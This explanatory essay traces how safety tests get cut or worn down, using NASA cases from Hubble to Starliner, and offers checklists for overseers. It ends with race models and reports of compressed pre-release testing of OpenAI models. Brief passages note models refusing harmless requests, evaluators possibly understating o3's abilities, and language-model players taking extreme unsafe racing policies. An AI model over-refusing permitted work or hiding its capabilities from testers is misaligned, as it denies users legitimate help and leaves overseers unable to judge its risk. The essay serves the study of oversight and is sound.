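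NASA later traced the shutdown to limits on the hydraulic system that steers the engines. Engineers had set the limits tightly to protect the stage on the ground, and in flight the engines would have kept firing. NASA fired the engines again on 18 March 2021, for just over eight minutes. The rocket made its first flight in November 2022 and sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon.

The Green Run turned up faults in valves and timing but apparently none that would have destroyed the rocket. NASA could still have been right to run it. If *p* was 10%, nine in ten such tests would find no fault that serious, even if all of them were worth running. The result also doesn't prove that the sceptics of 2019 were foolish. The campaign took nearly three times as long as NASA had allowed, so any estimate of its cost based on the official schedule would have been too low.

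### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990, and within two months astronomers found that it could not focus properly. Its main mirror was the wrong shape. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes how the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, polished the mirror very smoothly while following a faulty guide.

The guide was an optical instrument called a reflective null corrector. It projects a pattern of light matching the mirror's intended shape, and opticians polish the glass until it fits the pattern. One lens in the instrument was 1.3 millimetres out of position. Technicians had set the lens using a metal rod with a cap on the end, and the investigators thought that a chip in the cap's coating had caused light to reflect from the cap instead of the rod. The lens then wouldn't fit at the measured position, so someone added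 spacers.

Perkin-Elmer had proposed to rely on this one instrument to both shape and verify the mirror, and NASA had agreed. No one measured the spacing again after assembly. The designers had intended to make remeasurement possible, but the longest measuring rod no longer fitted inside the finished instrument.

Two other instruments revealed the error. The first, which Perkin-Elmer used for alignment, simulated a perfect mirror and should have produced a clean pattern, but it showed a distortion each time. The second, which used only lenses, measured the curve at the mirror's centre and also showed a distortion. Perkin-Elmer's optical division blamed both instruments because they were less precise than the null corrector. But the mirror's error was about three times as large as any error the first instrument was likely to make, and about 20 times as large as any the second was likely to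 make.

Some technical staff in the division were deeply worried and told their head of measurement and the division's manager, but the matter went no further. Quality inspectors could not help, because the division kept them out of the room where it assembled the instruments. The inspectors also reported to the project's own manager. The investigators recommended giving inspectors a separate route to top management and the authority to stop work.

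Cost played a part in several of these decisions. In 1981 and early 1982, the price of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, the schedule had slipped, and the telescope faced cancellation. The investigators found that concern about money and time discouraged independent tests. An advisory group suggested simple checks for a large error late in the work. Managers did not seriously consider the checks, mainly because they could not imagine such an error, and partly because of cost and schedule. When polishing ended, Perkin-Elmer dropped the final review of the data and moved the team to other work to save money.

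The decision not to test the whole telescope is easier to defend. An end-to-end test at full precision would have cost about as much as the telescope's entire optical assembly, since it could have needed two extra mirrors at least as large as the main one. Managers concluded that they couldn't afford such a test. But they had considered only tests that could confirm the mirror was perfect, and never priced a much cruder test that could have caught an error this large.

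A cheap, crude test can be worth running even when a large error seems very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance of such an error, that a crude test would catch it 95% of the time, and that finding it in orbit instead would add $1 billion in losses. The test is then worth $9.5 million. The Hubble project could also have used equipment it already had. Kodak had made a spare mirror by different methods, and either that mirror or Kodak's equipment could have provided a cross-check.

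In December 1993 astronauts fitted optics that corrected the blur in Hubble's images. They could do this because NASA had designed the telescope for visits by the shuttle, and few spacecraft can be repaired in orbit.

A waiver procedure can protect only the tests that someone has already written down. The Green Run was a planned test, so Bridenstine had to propose removing it and then listen to the objections. At Perkin-Elmer no one needed a waiver, because no rule required a second check of the mirror. Project rules classified the null corrector as standard test equipment, which exempted it from the reviews and records that flight hardware needed.

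### Artemis III

In February 2026 NASA made a decision that looks like the reverse of the 2019 proposal. Artemis III was to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole, but NASA (2026) announced on 27 February that the mission would instead fly in Earth orbit in 2027 to test the crew capsule, Orion, with one or both of the commercial landers under development. The landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028, so reports that NASA had added a test flight before the landing are correct.

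Two days earlier the safety panel had published its annual report, in which it judged the Artemis landing plan high risk and objected to its "stacking of firsts". The mission would have included the first use of SpaceX's lander, the first use of new spacesuits and the first docking between Orion and that lander in lunar orbit. According to NASA, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, responded that the agency was "already on the path to implementing change", so the report probably reinforced a decision he was already making. Science News' *NASA scraps its 2027 moon landing, adds two missions in 2028* reported that he also argued against going straight from a flight around the Moon to a landing without testing the steps between them.

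Universe Today's *Artemis III* attributes the change to delays in both landers, and the panel thought SpaceX's lander would "probably not" be ready for a crewed landing within the next few years. The change should therefore not be treated as a case of testing winning against a deadline. According to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*, the landing had already slipped to 2028, although Science News described it as due in 2027. If the 2028 date is right, the extra flight did not delay the landing, at least on paper, and a test that causes no delay is easy to approve. NASA also presented the change as a way to fly more often and compete with China, and it cancelled a planned upgrade of the rocket at the same time.

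The new flight will test some things much better than others. In the plan that NASA (2026) published in October, four astronauts spend about 14 days in orbit. They dock with a test version of Blue Origin's lander and work inside it for about two days, then dock with a test version of SpaceX's Starship for up to two hours without going in. NASA's preliminary plan replaces the rocket's upper stage with an inert "spacer", so the flight can't reveal faults in that stage. An Earth-orbit mission also can't test a landing or a launch from the Moon. Both landers will need to transfer very cold fuel in space, which no one had demonstrated as of May 2026, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026).

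Timing could also weaken the test. Wall (2026) noted in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA had still not announced a firm launch date by 23 October. If the flight slips to the end of 2027 or beyond while the landing stays in 2028, engineers will have little time to fix any problems they find. NASA would then have to either delay the landing or accept repairs that nobody has tested in space.

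### Questions for a waiver request

A waiver request should contain enough for someone outside the programme to redo the calculation and disagree with it. The person asking should answer these questions in writing, and sign the answers, before the date of the test:

1. What exactly will the programme not do, and who owns the requirement? Genesis managers accepted a change because they misread a bullet point. The request should describe the original test and the replacement side by side, in words that a manager from another field can follow.

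2. Which defects was the test supposed to find, and what will find each of them now? "Analysis" is an incomplete answer unless the request names the analyst, the method and the analyst's qualifications. A list of this kind would have shown at once that separate engine firings could not check the SLS tanks.

3. What are the estimates for *p*, *d*, *L* and the costs, who made them, and from what evidence? If nobody can estimate *p*, the request should give the break-even value and explain why the true figure is lower.

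4. How much earlier will the product be ready without the test? If another part is running even later, skipping the test may save no time at all.

5. Who bears the loss if the defect appears after deployment, and have they agreed to the risk? The programme's own signature isn't enough if its customers or crews would suffer most.

6. Which results so far don't fit the claim that the product works? The request should attach all of them, including any from instruments that the programme distrusts. Someone outside the team should judge the explanation for each.

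7. Is there a cheap test that would catch the worst errors, even if it can't confirm that everything is right?

8. Would the programme ask for this waiver if it were on schedule? A good request can point to something that has changed since the owner wrote the requirement, such as a simpler design or new data from earlier products. A late programme with no such change is asking someone else to accept more risk so that it can keep its date.

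9. What does the tester advise? The tester should write this part, and the programme should not be able to edit it.

10. If the waiver turns out to be a mistake, who can stop the product's use, how will the programme repair units already in service, and on what date does the permission expire?

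## Spotting a requirement that is being worn down

A waiver request at least records in writing that someone wants to drop a test. Managers can also wear a requirement down over several years through changes that each look too small to refuse.

Suppose the smoke-alarm company tests its first model for 60 days and cuts the test by 10% for each new model. The second model gets 54 days and the sixth gets 35. If testers need 60 days on average to find a hidden defect, the first cut lowers their chance of finding it from 63% to 59%. Few boards would delay a launch over four percentage points. By the sixth model the chance is 45%. Nobody proposed cutting the test by two fifths, but each manager compared the new plan only with the previous one.

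A run of successes makes the next cut to testing easier to approve, but it is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. The space shuttle program completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. A rocket with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster on each flight would have a 62% chance of surviving that many.

### Challenger's O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one to seal it and one as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how they learned that gas was reaching the rings and continued to fly the shuttle.

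| Date | What engineers found or asked for | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened under load, though the design analysis said it would close | Thiokol scheduled no further tests of the gap |
| January 1978 and January 1979 | Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre objected to the design in two memos, the first of which warned of "catastrophic failure" | The commission found no reply |
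| May 1980 | A review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint | NASA answered that existing and planned tests were enough |
| November 1981 | On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a main O-ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring stopped working as a backup once the joint opened under pressure | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no backup, and flights continued |
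| July 1985 | A backup ring in another booster joint showed erosion, so the main seal had failed | A Marshall manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it six times in a row |

As the damage grew, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. Thiokol said the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

The committee's 1980 request is the closest parallel to a dropped test. One of the two O-rings had failed and leaked in an earlier burst test, so the committee wanted NASA to repeat the test with one ring removed to see whether the other could hold alone. NASA replied that its other tests met the intent of the request. Some of those tests later helped convince Marshall's managers that the backup ring was unreliable, but the shuttle had flown five times by the time they changed the joint's classification.

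Three senior officials who took part in the launch review for Challenger's last flight did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. The night before launch, Thiokol engineers argued that the cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. According to the Rogers Commission, no one thought to invite a safety representative to that teleconference.

### Vaughan's explanation and the main objection to it

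The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "normalisation of deviance". People come to treat a repeated departure from the rules as acceptable because nothing bad has happened yet. She had begun by looking for misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules. According to a review reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, her years in the archives led her to a subtler explanation, which challenged some of the conclusions she had set out to confirm.

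*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaughan's argument that the people who authorised the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. They took each flight that survived O-ring damage as further evidence that the joint could tolerate it. Information about the danger also got lost between departments and levels of management, without anyone needing to hide it. Vaughan contrasted this with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers weigh the consequences of breaking a safety rule and break it when they expect to benefit.

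The main objection is that her account excuses people who had been warned. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. NASA engineers had called the design unacceptable more than eight years before the accident.

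Managers might have left the damage out of reviews for their superiors either to protect the schedule or because it had come to seem routine. But knowingly gambling on the O-rings made little sense as a way to protect the schedule, since losing a shuttle would cause far more delay than redesigning a joint. Vaughan's account therefore seems to better describe what most of these managers believed. They may still have been to blame, because someone can sincerely hold a belief that the evidence should have changed.

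Another weakness is hindsight. Most complicated machines run with some known departures from their specifications, but people usually investigate how those departures became normal only after an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases, which include Challenger, show how the process works but can't show how often it ends in failure.

### Columbia and the February 2004 date

The shuttle's design rules prohibited its external fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs showed foam coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA gradually came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem between flights.

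NASA's paperwork made it easy to miss that a requirement was being worn down. When a large piece of foam came off the space shuttle's external tank in 1983, NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after workers repaired the tiles, though the closing documents did not mention any correction to the foam. After another loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said it was not a safety issue.

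In October 2002 a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off and hit a shuttle booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording it as an in-flight anomaly, but managers declined. The next launch was due on 10 November, but managers asked the tank project to find the cause by 5 December. That deadline then slipped until after the planned return of the following mission, flown by Columbia. Foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

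Throughout these decisions, NASA was working toward a 19 February 2004 launch date for Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* says NASA set the date with Congress in 2001 to ease concerns about the station's cost and delays. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it an "artificial requirement" that created intense schedule pressure, and found that it encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike. NASA had already tolerated foam loss for two decades, so the date can't explain how the habit began. But when the October strike gave managers a new reason to stop and find the cause, the date made stopping harder.

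### Boeing's Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station. In 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop separate spacecraft, so it could still send up crews if one design had problems. SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020. Starliner first did so in June 2024, after two uncrewed flights that both had problems that mattered later.

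Before the first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, Boeing tested the flight software in separate segments instead of running it continuously from launch to docking. John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, told reporters in February 2020 that a continuous run would have taken more than 25 hours. He also said that a joint test with the rocket's maker would have exposed the main fault if it had continued past the capsule's separation from the rocket.

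That fault was in the capsule's clock. NASA explained after a joint review with Boeing that Starliner had copied the time from its rocket before the rocket had set the correct time for launch. Once the capsule was flying alone, its software acted as if it were at a different point in the mission. The capsule fired its thrusters too often, used too much fuel and could not reach the station. After the failure, engineers checked other parts of the code during the flight and found and fixed a second error, in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from its service module. The review listed 61 corrective actions, including better end-to-end testing.

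The thrusters had been a problem for longer. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Ten thrusters failed on that flight. In 2021, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut before a launch attempt, and Boeing replaced the service module. On the second uncrewed flight, in May 2022, three more thrusters failed.

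After 2019, the clock error was an obvious explanation for the thruster failures because it had overworked the thrusters. The 2022 flight had no such error, so engineers should have re-examined the heating problem when thrusters failed again. In a letter published by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that investigators had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly", and that some of their diagnoses were wrong.

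NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem. Its investigators later said this had the effect of "mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks". Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and Starliner could no longer move forward to dock. Controllers recovered four of them and Starliner docked, but NASA later decided to bring it home empty. On the way down, a thruster in the crew capsule failed, leaving a single working thruster for one direction of control. If that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station until March 2025, when they returned in a SpaceX capsule.

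### NASA's February 2026 report

NASA published its investigators' report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers fatal accidents and losses of $2 million or more. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that this mishap cost about $200 million.

The investigators found that the programme had been within six months of a scheduled launch date for 41 months, or about two thirds, of the five years before the crewed flight. SpaceQ (2026) quotes their conclusion that "persistent proximity to launch" had created a stressful environment, limited risk-reduction work and worn people out.

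They also interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. Some felt that during the debate over the astronauts' return, NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared raising an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described shouting in meetings. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case managers made the decision at one.

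The report named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's weak systems engineering, and a culture at NASA that accepted more risk because the agency wanted two working spacecraft. NASA (2026) acknowledged that its wish for two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

Isaacman had reasons to be hard on his predecessors and had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule, but NASA commissioned the investigation in February 2025 and it was finished that November, before he took office. The hands-off contract is a weaker explanation than the other two, because SpaceX also had a fixed-price contract under the same commercial programme and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026. Light supervision may be dangerous with some companies even if it is enough for others, and NASA had too little information to tell which.

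NASA's inspector general similarly concluded in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency was overconfident because of Boeing's long experience in space and accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also did not use its limited contractual right to Boeing's flight-simulator training data, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations. It then took 21 months to classify the 2024 flight as a serious mishap. The inspector general blamed ambiguous rules for the delay, while Isaacman said concern for the programme's reputation had played a part.

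Boeing did not dispute the report. It thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said that it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions", that it had changed its culture, and that crew safety was its highest priority. It remained committed to NASA's plan for two providers. According to Payload, Boeing's own investigation found programmatic and technical problems that the company had not known about or had not resolved before the crewed flight.

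Howell (2026) reported in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026. Isaacman has said that NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers have found and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. The next flight will carry only cargo. According to Spaceflight Now (2026), that flight had no date in June 2026 and could have been up to a year away.

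### Days planned and days run

An overseer can check for most kinds of erosion using records a programme already keeps. Any one sign may have a harmless cause, so it is a reason to ask questions before accusing anyone.

The length of the test is the easiest thing to record first. For each test, the overseer should record the days in the first approved plan, the days in the current plan and the days testers had with a complete, working product. The first figure matters because managers often shorten the plan before they shorten the test. Measured only against the current plan, every model at the smoke-alarm company would have received 100% of its planned days.

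Testers might have finished early because they had better equipment or a simpler product to test. Checking the list of test cases will usually show whether they skipped any. If they completed every case in 35 days, the programme has saved time without cutting the test. If they completed only 60% of the cases, the programme should restore the missing days or ask the requirement's owner for a waiver.

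### Repeat waivers

A second waiver of the same requirement suggests that the programme has stopped trying to meet it. If the requirement is out of date, its owner should change it openly and give reasons, so that the next programme doesn't need a waiver.

At Marshall, one manager both imposed the O-ring constraint and waived it, and people above him didn't know. A sensible rule would require someone more senior than the person who signed the first waiver to approve a second. On a third request, the programme would have to either fix the product or rewrite the requirement. Whoever chairs the release gate should also see a list of every waiver in force and how many times the programme has renewed each one.

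### Pass marks that move after the results

The overseer should keep a dated copy of the pass marks from before the first test and compare it with the version used to decide on release. This is especially important where the programme can change the rule itself, as AI developers do when they revise their own safety policies.

Sometimes the original pass mark was stricter than the product's use required, as with the hydraulic limits that cut short NASA's first Green Run firing. A good reason for a new mark should not depend on the result that failed the old one. Someone outside the programme should therefore review the reason and report the result against both marks. If the only argument is that the product survived, the old mark should stay in place until there is new evidence.

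### Anomalies closed without a cause

Each anomaly record should state what happened, what caused it, what evidence supports that cause and what the programme changed. The overseer can then count how many closed records lack a cause, or describe only a repair to the damage, as NASA's foam records did.

Engineers can't always find a cause, and some faults are too minor to justify months of work. It can be reasonable to close the record of such a fault if they can show that its worst plausible version would do no harm. Otherwise the record should stay open and appear at the release gate as an unexplained risk. A recurrence should automatically reopen a closed record, because it suggests the diagnosis or the repair was wrong. Under that rule, the three thruster failures in 2022 would have reopened the record of the ten in 2019.

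### A launch date that is always near

When the launch date keeps slipping but always looks close, a long test never seems to fit the schedule. Suppose a proper thruster investigation takes nine months and launch is always six months away. At every review, starting the investigation would delay the launch by three months, so managers put it off. After five years of this, they would have had time to complete it six times.

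To check for this, the overseer can plot the forecast launch date at each monthly review and count the reviews at which it was less than six months away. Delays may be excusable if the product is finished and waiting for weather or a free launch pad. If they come from unfinished work, the programme should withdraw the date and list the tests and repairs that must come first. Managers can set a new date when those are done, or when the remaining work has taken about as long as forecast for several months running. Isaacman similarly said NASA should stop setting "endless target launch dates" that it could not meet.

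### A reversed burden of proof

An overseer can detect that a requirement is being worn down by asking what will happen if the evidence is inconclusive. If the product will fly anyway, objectors have to prove it unsafe.

It can be fair to ask an objector for evidence when a product has already passed its required tests and nothing has changed. Otherwise anyone could block it indefinitely by expressing a doubt. The Starliner return decision was also harder than an ordinary launch decision, because the astronauts had to come home and each option carried some risk. Before a launch, the programme can usually wait, so the chair of the gate review should ask the programme team to present the case for safety first, and record a lack of evidence as a reason to hold.

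### Protecting dissent

Engineers often notice that a requirement is being worn down before an overseer can see it in the records, but they need a safe way to report it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them upward outside the chain of managers under pressure to deliver. An engineer should be able to send an objection directly to the tester or the board and get a signed answer before the release decision. If nobody answers by then, the release should not go ahead. This rule would have required a reply to the two Marshall memos, whatever their recipient thought of them.

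Written objections also reduce the advantage of people who argue loudest or attend the most meetings. To discourage retaliation, someone outside the programme should review any cut in an objector's pay, ranking or duties in the year or two after the objection. This review won't catch every slight. Some objections will be wrong, but the response should still address the evidence and not punish the person who raised it.

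A programme with no recorded objections may have no serious problems, or its staff may have given up reporting them. An anonymous survey on whether people have held back a safety concern in the past year, and why, can help tell these apart. If many have, the overseer should, before the next release gate, interview staff away from their managers and compare what they say with the open anomalies and waivers.

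## How competition shortens the testing of AI models

AI developers can face competitive pressure to cut testing whenever a rival is about to release a model.

Developers usually run several kinds of test on a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) before releasing it. Some tests check its everyday behaviour. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measured how often its models o3 and o4-mini produced hateful or illicit content, and how often they refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as translating a question about bombs into Spanish. Other tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which of these capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

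The developer's own staff run many of these tests, and outsiders run others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its published account of the model's risks and tests, more than 100 external "red teamers" tried to make GPT-4o misbehave, in 45 languages. Developers also work with outside organisations that test AI models, called third-party evaluators. One of them, METR, gives models software tasks of increasing length to see how much they can do unaided.

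### What a rival's release does to the cost of waiting

When a rival releases a similar model, each extra day of testing costs a developer more. In the earlier hypothetical rocket example, raising the cost of delay from $1 million to $2 million a day would move the sensible day to stop testing from about day 72 to about day 31.

A rival's release may also make testing look less beneficial. If criminals can already use the rival's model to write malicious software, holding back a second model with the same ability prevents less harm than holding back the only one. The developer may be right about this and still make things worse by releasing early, because that gives the rival the same reason to rush its next model.

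### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a small mathematical model of this kind of competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

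A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Haste matters more when *µ*, the upper limit of the capability range, is small. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.1, this is enough to beat any team that keeps its precautions. If they range from 0 to 10, the most capable team will usually win anyway.

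The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all the teams choose the same *s*. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's win, because either AI works with probability *s*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.
- The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

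Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter, while the advantage it gets from cutting them stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

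| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the risk here because teams can then judge when a gamble would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead can choose complete safety.

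Adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than haste, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With *µ* = 5 and enmity *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. With *µ* = 2 and five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

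If *s* stands for the care a developer takes in testing before release, the model explains why a company that fears a disaster might still cut its tests. But it assumes that one winner takes everything, that only the winner's AI can do harm, and that each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. AI companies, by contrast, release new models repeatedly and can watch each other's releases.

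### How people behave in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online race game in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, unless a setback wiped out their earnings.

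The winner's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

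The researchers found this pattern after their original predictions failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. Being further ahead made an Unsafe choice less likely, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

Armstrong and colleagues' race model assumes that teams weigh each small increase in risk exactly. The experiment casts doubt on this assumption, because its players showed no detectable response when the maximum risk rose by half. If developers behave like these players, seeing a rival take a shortcut could influence them more than a new estimate of the danger.

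The experiment can't test the model's other main claims. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. Every game had two players who could see each other's progress, so the results don't show how people would act with more rivals or less information. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two players, but its players are language models, whose policies were more extreme than people's, so it is poor evidence of how a company's managers would act.

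### More rivals, more information and one company's restraint

Later theoretical work is consistent with the race model on the effect of adding competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

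The effect of information is less clear. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may compete harder. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) instead examines how quickly one firm learns that the other has stopped. If firms learn this quickly, one that carries on alone gains only a short lead, so neither has much reason to hold out.

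How long a developer tests a model could depend on what it knows about its rivals. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may cut its tests, but one that can quickly confirm the rival has paused to test can risk doing the same. Confirming this is difficult when companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in a model of two firms.

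In the main scenario of Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power they devote to making models more capable, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

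These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that developers would choose that pace. The model therefore can't show that real companies are racing that hard. It is more useful for showing which kind of rule helps. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan's model suggests that such audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but that each company would gain as much as before from moving faster.

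### The record of testing windows

People most often start from the figure of six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, says the company spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model using lessons from adversarial testing. The *GPT-4 System Card* adds that training ended in August 2022 and that OpenAI had been testing and improving the model since then. The six months therefore included improvements to the model as well as tests, and the figure does not show how long any outside tester had.

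The evidence on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is better because both sides agree on the main fact. In July 2024 the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that OpenAI had compressed the dangerous-capability tests in its new safety framework into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Three anonymous sources said staff had felt pressured. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

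A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests confirmed that testing took a single week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. His team had rehearsed in advance and arranged for human testers in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

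The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let managers keep the date without ignoring a bad result, but it did not give anyone more time to find one. The team also warned the internal advisory group that it would have little time to review the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

The evaluator METR reported in February 2025 that it had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during development) one week before the model's release. This is strong evidence about METR's own access, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI's staff or other evaluators had to test the model.

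In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had recently had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, including o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources compared the few days for o3 with six months for GPT-4, which exaggerates the change if the six months included time spent fixing the model.

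The report also raised concerns about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether fine-tuning (specialised further training) could make its models more useful to someone developing a biological weapon, but it had done so only with older, less capable models. It had also run some safety tests on checkpoints instead of the final models, which a former employee called bad practice.

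OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. It also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's account of its o3 evaluation partly supports the critics. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time", using only simple software to help the model carry out tasks. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. Its results may therefore have understated what o3 could do, and in a safety test, understating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overstating them.

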